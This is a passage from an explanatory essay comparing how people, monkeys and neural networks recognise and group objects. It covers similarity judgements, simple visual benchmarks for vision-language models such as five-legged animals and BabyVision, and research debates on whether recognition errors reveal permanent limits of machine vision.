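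They learned that rule within a few days, reaching about 90% accuracy, and could apply it to new pictures. Their mistakes were often understandable. They had trouble with a coiled snake, and with a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate. They also learned to separate mammals from other animals, natural objects from manufactured ones, and large things from small ones when the pictures were the same size.

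People made almost no errors, so the researchers estimated each picture's difficulty from response times as well as choices. Pictures that slowed people down also tended to be hard for monkeys, with moderate correlations of 0.30 to 0.43. Some of this resemblance may come from pictures that would be hard for any observer.

The monkeys failed to learn a rule that separated Western cultural objects, such as Easter eggs, from Eastern ones, such as mooncakes. They also did badly at separating things related to fire from things related to water. Networks trained only on images had similar trouble.

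| Sorting task | People | Monkeys | Networks trained only on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or water | nearly perfect | 46–64% | 53–75% |
| Western or Eastern | nearly perfect | about 50% | 46–60% |

Guessing would score 50%. Knowledge about fire links a lighter and a fire extinguisher, which look nothing alike. CLIP, which learned from images with text, did better than chance on both tasks. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' results most resembled those of networks trained without language, while people's results most resembled those of CLIP and a later model, SigLIP2. The commentary *How monkeys carve up the visual world* suggests that the gap "hints at where vision ends and cultural knowledge begins".

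The role of language itself is less certain, because CLIP and SigLIP2 also had much larger training sets than most of the other networks. Zhang and colleagues also compared observers by how often they sorted each picture correctly, so people, who were nearly always right, may look closest to whichever models scored highest. Even so, the monkeys' failures fit badly with a simple division between biological and artificial vision. Neither macaques nor ImageNet networks have had a chance to learn what a mooncake is, and they fail the cultural task in much the same way.

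### Choosing the odd one out

In the monkey study, the experimenters chose the rules, but another kind of experiment leaves that choice to the observer. People see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out, without being told what criteria to use. Someone who picks the tree when shown a boat, a car and a tree has in effect judged the boat and the car to be the most similar pair.

This tests the second step in the argument from mistakes more directly than naming does, because that step concerns which objects a system represents as similar. To test a network, researchers compare its representations of the three pictures, find the closest two, and count the remaining object as its choice.

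One choice reveals little, but researchers can use millions of choices to work out which properties, or dimensions, explain them. They give each object a short list of numbers, one for each dimension, and calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with these invented values for a person.

| Object | To do with transport | Made of wood |
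|---|---|---|
| Boat | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 2 |

The similarity of the boat and the car is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. For the boat and the tree it is 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, and for the car and the tree it is 0. Softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into percentages, then gives an 87% chance that the boat and the car are the chosen pair and the tree is the odd one out.

Now suppose a network has the same two dimensions but gives less weight to transport and more to wood. The boat gets 1 for transport and 2 for wood, the car gets 1 and 0, and the tree stays at 0 and 2. The boat and the tree now have a similarity of 4, while the boat and the car have a similarity of 1. The network groups the boat with the tree and picks the car as the odd one out 94% of the time, even though it represents both properties.

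In a real study, a program derives the dimensions from the choices. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the predicted choices match the actual ones as well as possible. It also penalizes large numbers, which pushes most of the numbers to zero and leaves each object with only a few dimensions. To name a dimension, the researchers look at the objects with the highest numbers on it and try to say what they have in common.

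Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this for people and for VGG-16. Some of the network's dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal, and others appearance, such as colour or texture. Visual properties clearly dominated in the network, while people relied mainly on what a thing is or what it is for. This fits Arryn Robbins's example of the coffee mug and the glass of water.

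Even when a network dimension and a human dimension looked the same, judging by their highest-scoring pictures, other objects could score substantially differently on the two. A label such as "animal" can therefore make a network look more human-like than it is. VGG-16 is an old network with an unusually strong texture bias, so newer models may have a quite different balance of visual and semantic dimensions.

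### Retraining on human judgements

If a network groups objects differently from people, researchers can try to teach it the human groupings. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did so in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They focused on broad categories, such as the one that includes both cars and aeroplanes.

People had already made millions of odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on so few pictures would tend to memorise them and lose other abilities, so the researchers used these choices indirectly.

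1. They took a strong existing model, a version of SigLIP, and left its weights unchanged. They added a small adjustable part and trained only that part to predict people's choices.
2. They used this "teacher" model to produce human-like choices for a much larger collection of pictures.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to group those pictures as the teacher did.

After training on human judgements, the student models agreed with people more often on a range of similarity tasks, including new ones that involved both fine and very broad distinctions. They were also less certain about choices that people took longer to make. This improvement in uncertainty is more interesting than the increased agreement, some of which would be expected from the training, because it involves more than learning the right answers.

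The students also became better at learning a new category from a few examples and more robust to distribution shifts. These gains suggest that the human groupings contain information useful for recognition that the original training had not provided. They also make it unlikely that the students merely memorised a list of human preferences.

A student model that groups a boat with a car may not have learned why people do. It might have learned that both carry passengers, or only that the teacher model places pictures of vehicles close together. A better test would use an object whose appearance and use suggest different groups, such as a bed shaped like a racing car. If the model moved the bed closer to cars when asked about shape and closer to sofas when asked about sleeping, it would be regrouping objects to suit the task, as people do.

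## Simple visual tests for vision-language models

Most of the tests so far involve identifying an object or saying what it resembles. Such tests now reveal less about vision-language models, which can describe most photographs well. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that describing an odd scene, such as a man ironing on a moving taxi, had become a standard check for a new model. Researchers looking for the models' limits turned to tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as following a line, counting legs or finding two identical shapes.

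Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) also had doubts about benchmarks that look much harder. In *Baby Vision*, they cite a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that come with images, without being given the images. A good score may therefore owe a lot to general knowledge and to clues in the wording.

### Lines, circles and circled letters

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues modelled their test on an optician's eye exam. GPT-4o did very well on real eye charts, where each symbol stands alone, so the researchers drew shapes that overlap, touch or sit close together. In one task, the model has to name the letter circled by a red oval in the word "Subdermatoglyphic". The researchers gave seven such tasks to four leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

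| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
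| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The overall average was 58% with circles and pentagons counted as separate tasks, and would be 61% with them counted as one. The researchers compare the 58% with the 100% they expected people to score.

Blurry vision would explain some of the errors, such as naming the letter next to the circled one, but not all of them. GPT-4o sometimes answered the two-circle question incorrectly even when the gap between the circles was as wide as a circle's radius. The models' accuracy on grids almost doubled when each cell contained a word, although the words don't change the number of rows.

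Misunderstood questions don't explain the models' errors. When the researchers moved the circles apart so that they no longer overlapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. More time to reason didn't help, at least in the models of that period. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that writes out its reasoning first scored 71.6%, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary version.

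Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues chose arrangements they expected to be difficult, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how often these models misread ordinary pictures. The models are also long out of date. But newer models still had trouble following lines in January 2026, when the best one Chen and colleagues tested solved 30% of their mazes and adults solved 95%.

### What the encoder represented

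A model's wrong answer about two circles could come from its image encoder or its language part. To distinguish these possibilities, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used a probe, a very simple classifier that adds up weighted numbers from the encoder's representation of the image rather than from the pixels. If a classifier this simple can find the answer, the representation must contain it in a fairly accessible form.

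The researchers needed access to the models' internal values, so they used two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest version of LLaVA-OneVision. For the circles, they trained a probe on 8,880 images and tested it on 1,110 new ones. For the crossing lines, they used 4,410 images for training and 945 for testing.

| | Phi-3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing lines, probe | 99.5% | 100% |
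| Crossing lines, model's own answers | 33% | 38% |
| Two circles, probe | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two circles, model's own answers | 73% | 84% |

Phi-3.5's answers about the lines were no better than guessing, although its encoder's representation almost always distinguished the three possibilities. Another comparison also suggests that errors can arise after the image has been encoded. The largest and smallest versions of LLaVA-OneVision have the same image encoder but different language models, and the version with the larger language model was much better at naming circled letters.

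The probe had an advantage because it learned from thousands of labelled examples of a single task. A probe trained only on circles that were far apart or deeply overlapping did poorly on close ones, while one trained on close circles got all of them right. So the information was present, but using it took training on the right examples, and ordinary training may never have required the language model to learn this. The researchers ran probes on only two of the seven tasks and didn't have access to the encoders of the four commercial models.

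Even so, the result weakens the second step of the argument from mistakes, which holds that a system's errors show how it represents objects. Someone who saw only Phi-3.5's answers would wrongly conclude that it represents crossing and separate lines the same way.

### Describing the picture before answering

Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025) objected in *Are VLMs Really Blind* that the models could do better on these tasks if asked differently. They tried three small or inexpensive models on eight tasks, several from the original test.

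1. A language model picked out key words from the question, such as "count", "intersections" and "circles".
2. The vision-language model wrote a detailed caption for the image, using those words as a guide.
3. A language model read the caption and answered the question without seeing the image.

| Average accuracy | Direct question | Caption first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 39.6% | 44.0% |
| PaliGemma | 27.6% | 40.8% |
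| GPT-4o mini | 43.9% | 58.0% |

GPT-4o mini's accuracy at judging whether two lines cross rose from 58% to 96%, which would be hard to explain if the model couldn't see the lines at all.

The averages are less persuasive. Gemini Flash did the third step for all three models, so PaliGemma and GPT-4o mini had help from another system. When Gemini Flash answered from its own captions, the gain was only 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues report that captions consistently matched or beat direct questions, but accuracy fell in 5 of their 24 combinations of model and task. For example, PaliGemma's accuracy on nested squares fell from 60% to 40%.

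They found no consistent improvement in counting. Their explanation is that web captions rarely give an exact number when a picture contains many objects, so models get little practice at counting.

### Dogs with five legs

In the 2024 test, all four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, the accuracy of three of them fell almost to zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, its answer was "5" in 99.7% of cases. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the models were giving the number of rings in the Olympic logo.

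*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this kind of error. The researchers changed one detail of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe or an extra row to a chessboard, and asked models plain questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People checked the pictures and rejected unclear ones.

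The researchers tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered images, but they averaged 17% on the altered ones.

| Altered subject | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% |
| Board games with a row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% |
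| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess sets with a piece missing or replaced | 26% |
| Optical illusions | 51% |

The optical illusions raise the average, which is only 11% for the other six subjects. Each illusion has two possible answers, so 51% is about what guessing would produce.

Roughly nine out of ten wrong answers matched what is normally true, such as four legs for a dog. These made up about 76% of all answers. When asked simply "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right on about 25% of the altered pictures, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because they kept answering "yes".

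Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of "normal" answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background leads a model to give the familiar answer. For the animals and logos, a program cut the object out of the photograph, but for some other subjects the researchers changed the object too. For example, they redrew flags to look substantially different from the originals, which also makes the flags harder to recognise. The result still supports their main explanation, since a model that doesn't recognise a flag can't rely on what it has learned about that flag.

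This is a shortcut, like using water to recognize boats, except that the cue here is the object's identity. The encoders again seem to capture the necessary information, since a probe that used only their representations was 95% accurate at counting the animals' legs.

Answering "four" when a dog appears to have five legs can be reasonable. Suppose one dog photograph in a million shows a dog with five legs, and a system counts legs correctly 95% of the time. When it counts five, the odds that the dog has five legs are only about 19 in a million, so "four" is by far the better answer in everyday use.

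A sensible observer should change this policy after learning that somebody has altered the pictures. Vo and colleagues showed the models examples of five-legged pumas with the correct count, but this didn't help, and some models' answers expressed doubt about the examples. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little.

Larger models and image tools didn't solve the problem either. In two families of open models, the larger versions gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller ones. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the pictures, its accuracy rose only from 23% to 25%, mainly because it used them on fewer than a third of the questions. But two small models with specific training in counting averaged 36%, more than twice the score of the five leading models.

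People given limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on these pictures. The low end of that range reflects people's own tendency to see what they expect when they are in a hurry. The models were not under time pressure, yet they almost never detected the extra legs. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025.

### Puzzles for children

BabyVision, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, tests a wider range of visual skills. The researchers picked about 100 example puzzles from textbooks and development tests for children under 12. They searched the web for similar images and wrote new questions about them. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, in four groups: spotting fine differences, following lines, understanding three-dimensional shapes, and continuing patterns.

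Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions and averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score among the models, 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The best open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 22.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line to the right endpoint | 90% | 13% | 32% |
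| Find identical figures | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| Count the blocks in a three-dimensional pile | 100% | 21% | 16% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Choose the view of an object from another side | 94% | 67% | 50% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% | 68% |

In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each route in confident detail but switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

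Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so the scores for individual types are rough. They also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13% on the line-following puzzles in the table but 83% on another set that also involves tracing curves through crossings. Most other models scored zero on the second set.

The comparison with children, which has attracted the most attention, has the least evidence behind it. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school population, tried 20 of the puzzles during a 45-minute lesson. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions. According to the paper's summary, even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, but one model outscored them.

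Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". On this account, the models turn an image into something like a description before reasoning about it, and a description can't capture the exact curve of a line. A person can trace the line with a finger without describing its shape.

They tested part of this idea by giving 280 of the puzzles to image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three generators they scored solved any of the maze or line-following puzzles. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the drawing test used different models and required the exact route. Still, the result suggests that the models' trouble with lines doesn't come only from having to describe them.

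### Later scores, and what they measure

Developers soon began to report BabyVision scores for their own models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2.6*, its description of its 2026 model, that the model scored 39.8% by itself and 68.5% when it could run Python programs.

These are answers to different questions. With Python, a model can write a program to enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or follow a line of one colour. The 68.5% is a fair measure of what the whole system can do for someone who needs a maze solved. For the question of whether the model sees as people do, 39.8% is more relevant, because a program that compares pixels doesn't work much like a person looking at two shapes. (People use aids too, of course, such as a pencil in a maze.)

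Lists of scores can hide this difference. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* ranking, last updated in June 2026, puts Kimi K2.6 first with 68.5% and has no note about Python. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B is second with 44.6%, and a larger Qwen3.5 model is third with 40.2%. The list doesn't show whether the Qwen models used tools. If they didn't, both scored higher than Kimi K2.6 did without tools.

The Qwen scores suggest rapid progress among open models, since the best one in January scored 22.2%. But developers reported all four scores on the list themselves, and LLM Stats marks none of them as verified. A developer can choose the instructions, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. Even under identical conditions, a score near 50% on 388 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The list also contains no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it provides little evidence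 about the strongest systems of 2026.

Training creates a further difficulty because the questions and answers are public and may end up in later models' training data. A developer can also train a model on similar puzzles without copying the original questions. Chen and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen model and 1,400 new puzzles, rewarding the model whenever its final answer was correct.

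| Accuracy of the small Qwen model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 13.1% | 17.9% |
| Completing flat patterns | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Continuing logical patterns | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| All line-following puzzles and mazes | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Practice nearly doubled the score on one type of puzzle but did not improve line following. A higher total may therefore mean that a model has learned certain types of puzzle rather than improved its vision in general. Learning from similar examples isn't cheating, since children also get better at mazes with practice. But a rising BabyVision score isn't enough to show a general improvement, which has to be tested on visual tasks that played no part in the training.

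### Not seeing and not knowing

Answering the questions in BabyVision requires hardly any factual knowledge. Everyday questions about photographs often require more, so a wrong answer to one may have nothing to do with vision. If someone photographs a moth and asks where the species comes from, a model might fail to recognise the moth, or it might recognise it but not know its range.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know*, devised a procedure for telling these errors apart. (The first author is a different Vo from the one who studied five-legged dogs.)

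1. They asked the model whether the picture showed the correct thing, such as a pale tussock moth, and then whether it showed each of three wrong things of the same general kind. The model passed only if it answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three. Guessing would succeed one time in 16.
2. If the model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked again and included the name: "Where does the pale tussock moth come from?"
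3. If the answer was now right, they counted the error as a fact that the model knew but had failed to recall from the picture. If it was still wrong, they counted it as an unknown fact.

In one example, a model recognised the pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, but gave its home as the east coast of North America. In another, a model placed the Mukden Palace in Beijing instead of Shenyang because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. Only the second error comes from misidentifying the picture.

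The researchers applied the procedure to four fairly small open models, using about 7,000 questions in two sets, one on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the other on plants and animals. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white picture.

| Share of all questions, lowest to highest model | Famous subjects | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
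| Didn't recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it, but didn't know the fact | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Recognised it and knew the fact, but didn't recall it | 14–21% | 13–21% |

Most errors on these questions came after recognition, partly because the questions all ask for facts. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for tests that use mazes or pictures of five-legged dogs.

The first step probably also makes the models look better at recognition than they are. The three wrong names were random members of a broad group, such as other mammals. A model that can tell only that an animal is a small rodent could choose the right name over "elephant", "giraffe" and "whale" without knowing the species. *Failing to See or Failing to Know* acknowledges that a model may pass with too coarse a representation, and warns against treating the categories as proven causes.

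It is also hard to tell from a model's internal values whether it lacks a fact or has failed to recall it. The researchers trained probes to predict each kind of outcome from those values before the model began to answer. The probes predicted fairly well whether the model would recognise the subject, but they did only slightly better than chance at separating unknown facts from unrecalled ones.

The errors on five-legged dogs don't fit any of these categories. The encoders' representations contained the number of legs in the image, and the models had learned how many legs a dog normally has, but they relied on that knowledge when the question required counting.

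The same procedure could help explain why a chat assistant calls a boat a tree. The user could ask whether the picture shows a boat, then ask the same about a tree, a car and a house. If the assistant gets all four right, it can evidently tell a boat from a tree, so the first answer probably came from a fault in how it used its representation of the picture. If it fails, the cause is still uncertain, because the yes-or-no answers also pass through the language part of the model. Phi-3.5, for example, failed to count crossing lines that its encoder had represented almost perfectly.

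## Do recognition errors show a permanent limit?

A permanent limit is one that no amount of data, scale or retraining could remove from a given kind of system. Even if a chat assistant calls a boat a tree, and further questions confirm that it can't tell the two apart, the next version might be able to, so the failure doesn't necessarily show a permanent limit.

BagNet has such a limit, because it can't relate distant parts of a picture. This is clear from its design, without looking at its errors. Most networks have no restriction this obvious, and the question is whether their errors are evidence of a hidden one.

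### Patterns and models of the world

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. In pattern recognition, the learner finds features that pictures with the same label share. In model building, the learner works out what parts a thing has, how they fit together and what causes what. It can then use the model to explain what it sees, imagine alternatives and plan. They think that human learning is mainly model building and that the networks of their time mostly recognised patterns.

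After seeing one picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, a person can recognise other examples, pick out the wheels and handlebars, sketch variations, and combine its parts with those of other vehicles to invent a new one. Networks trained on ImageNet were given hundreds or thousands of pictures per category and learned mainly to assign the label.

The researchers also built a program that represents a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. It recognised a new character from a single example as well as people did, so at least one machine could learn this way in a narrow field.

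"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" traces some errors to missing models of the world. In one example, a captioning network described a photograph of an airliner crashing in Taiwan as "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". The caption named the main object correctly but didn't reflect the forces acting on it. This is good evidence about one network, but it can't show that no network could learn to tell a parked plane from a crashing one. By 2024, describing unusual scenes had become a routine check for new vision-language models.

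Lake and colleagues don't claim a permanent limit. They expect future networks to look very different and say these networks may acquire intuitive physics and causal reasoning, either through learning or because researchers build in those abilities.

Lake and colleagues' comparison of people and machines playing the video game Frostbite shows why the choice of measure matters. The first network scored less than 10% of a professional player's score after 924 hours of play, and an improved version reached 83%. But after two hours, about as much practice as the professional had, the improved version was below 3.5%, when random play would get about 1.5%. It came close to the professional's score in the end but learned far more slowly. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that people bring years of experience to a new game, so the difference in speed doesn't come only from how people and machines learn.

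In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses systems from 2022 and argues that the patterns such systems learn are "superficial not conceptual". One system, Gato, gave three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. The first was right, but the second described a man throwing the ball at the pitcher, and the third mentioned a batter and a catcher who weren't in the picture.

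Marcus also describes a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the driver intervened. He thinks the system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but not a person carrying a stop sign. But the article includes no record of what the car's software detected. In the Tempe case, such a record showed that much of the harm came from rules outside the recognition system.

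In a 2018 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning", the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that programs don't understand the situations they process, and that their unhumanlike errors are a sign of this. A person who sees a boat heading for a jetty expects a bump and perhaps an angry owner, but a program could label the boat and the jetty correctly without representing any of that.

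Marcus and Mitchell identify something that a correct label doesn't test, but their examples can't show that AI will never achieve it. Marcus writes that machines may someday be as smart as people, though in 2022 he thought this was probably decades away.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, comes closer to claiming a limit. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that machines need to learn a model of the physical world from video and other sensory data, because text contains too little information about it. His alternative also uses neural networks, so if he is right, the limit applies to one way of building and training them. Mislabelled photographs are only a small part of his case.

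### What networks fail to explain about human vision

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published online in 2022 by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, has the longest list of failures. Jeffrey Bowers is the psychologist who remarked on the cat and the guacamole. The paper argues that networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision, even though many researchers call them the best models of human vision.

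Those researchers rely largely on how well networks predict human errors or brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply, borrowing a comparison from other researchers, that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two work in entirely different ways. To find out whether a network works as people do, an experimenter has to change one thing in a picture and see whether the network and people respond alike.

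In one such experiment, people learned a set of figures made of connected lines and then saw two kinds of altered copy. In the first kind, a single line had moved so that, for example, it joined its neighbour from below instead of from above. In the second, two lines had moved and more pixels had changed, but every line kept its relation to the others. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely made that mistake with the first. Networks mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on relations of this sort.

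In another task, people see two short vertical lines, one above the other, and judge whether the upper one is shifted slightly left or right. This becomes much harder when a square surrounds the lines. Adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and treat the lines as separate. Standard networks don't show this improvement.

Networks outperform people on some tasks. They have learned to sort about a million pictures of random static into 1,000 categories assigned at random, which no person could do. Bowers and colleagues suspect that networks also use this ability to memorise when they classify ordinary photographs.

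*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2023 with commentaries from other researchers. In one of these, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann (2023) accepts that networks fail many psychological tests, but replies that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". The commentary gives the example of texture bias, which some networks have since replaced with a human-like shape bias. In the anagram tests, however, a higher shape bias did not always come with better recognition of whole objects.

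Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision. On this view, a failed experiment counts against the network tested and helps researchers design the next one. That seems right, but it makes the whole approach very hard to refute, because researchers can always propose another network.

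A group that includes Martin Schrimpf, one of the makers of Brain-Score, objects that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives. Bowers and colleagues partly concede this in their original article, noting that psychologists' own models typically can't identify objects in photographs at all, though one reproduces some of the effect of the extra squares.

In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) agree that deep networks will play an important role in modelling human vision, though the two sides still disagree about what models are for and how to judge their resemblance to people. So the best-known critics of these networks as models of vision do not predict that networks can never see as people do, although their experiments are strong evidence that the networks tested saw differently.

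### What a system can do and what a test lets it show

Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), gives a reason for caution about all such failures. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

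Firestone has three suggestions for fairer tests of machines.

- Give the machine human limitations, as Elsayed's team did with a filter that imitated the eye.
- Give people the machine's limitations, as Zhou and Firestone did by making them choose from a network's labels.
- Where the two can't do the same task fairly, give each a version suited to it.

A related problem is that experimenters often compare only first answers. One person shown Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", although both see a marble man. Likewise, a network that labels a teapot with a dimpled surface "golf ball" may have "teapot" as its second choice. This doesn't explain the older networks' errors, though, because VGG-19's top five guesses for Baker's re-textured silhouettes rarely included the right shape.

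If every failure could be blamed on the test, no result would count against a machine. Firestone avoids this by explaining when a difference should count as deep, using the example of a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Because chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of speech, Nim's trainers taught him sign language instead. He still didn't learn the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability.

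Firestone's example of a deep difference between people and machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. In an earlier study, Kim and others trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but they stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The best network failed to learn one problem from a million examples, though people learn it from six. Ducklings and bees can learn to tell same from different. Firestone could find nothing unfair in the test.

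Funke, Borowski and colleagues got a different result in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). Kim's networks had at most six layers, while theirs, ResNet-50, was much deeper and had already been trained on ImageNet. It reached high accuracy on all the same-or-different problems after 28,000 examples. A difference that looked fundamental in 2018 had disappeared on that test within two years, with the same basic kind of network. With only 1,000 examples, the network still did worse on these problems than on those about position, but people come to such problems with a lifetime of visual experience.

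### Five rules, and two ways to be misled

Funke and colleagues list five things to check in any comparison between people and machines.

1. Isolate the property in question, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the test conditions as similar as possible.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism that is enough for a task is also necessary for it.
4. Test whether the conclusion holds for other tasks and pictures.
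5. Watch for human bias in the design of the test and in the reading of its results.

The second rule changed the conclusion drawn from an experiment in which Ullman and others had cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly, with the share of people who were right falling by an average of 0.71 between the smallest crop that people could recognise and the next one down. For computer programs, the drop on the same crops was only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that people use features critical for recognition that the programs lacked.

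But people had determined which crops to use. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a version of BagNet to choose the crops, the network's confidence in the right label fell by 0.99. It was at least as sensitive to a small loss of detail as people were, but to different details. They also point out that Ullman's reasoning would apply equally to people. People do badly on crops chosen by a machine, but nobody concludes from this that human vision lacks something critical for recognition.

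An unfair test can also overstate a machine's abilities. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether an outline was closed or had a gap. It was right 99.95% of the time, while people scored 88% in a similar test. But its accuracy fell to about chance on some sets with thicker or differently coloured lines, so the high score didn't show that it had learned what a closed shape is. BagNet then got nearly 90% on the original task, although it can't follow a line around a shape. It apparently used short line ends to identify the open outlines.

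The one certain limit is that BagNet can't represent a whole outline, but that result barely showed it, even though the test seemed to require whole outlines. So high scores, like low ones, are weak evidence about whether a limit exists.

### Judging machines by an idealised human

Firestone warns that people who laugh at a machine's mistakes may be comparing it with humans at their best. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which he defines as scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. He examines four common complaints about deep networks, including their need for large amounts of data and their vulnerability to adversarial examples, and argues that the human mind has many of the same faults.

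Human vision produces strange errors. One photograph of a dress looked black and blue to some people and white and gold to others. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), about half the people counting passes in a video of a ball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

Eckstein and colleagues compared people and networks in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017). People searching a picture of a room often missed an object, such as a toothbrush, when it was far too large for its surroundings, but the networks did not show this weakness. People probably miss the giant toothbrush because they know what size toothbrushes are and search accordingly. A critic who judged people as people judge machines might instead take the error as evidence that they don't understand the scene.

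These examples weaken the case that an odd error shows a lack of understanding. They don't show that people and networks make errors for the same reasons, and even an illusion they share may have different causes. Many people see movement in "rotating snakes", a still picture of coloured rings, and researchers have found a network that responds to it as if it were moving. In people, the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which the network doesn't have, so Funke and colleagues argue that the mechanisms must differ.

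Buckner also sets aside the abilities that matter most to Lake and colleagues. He calls it an open empirical question whether networks can combine parts in new ways, apply what they learn to very different tasks, or distinguish causes from correlations. His argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who treats the guacamole cat as proof of a limit, but it doesn't address the argument about causal models.

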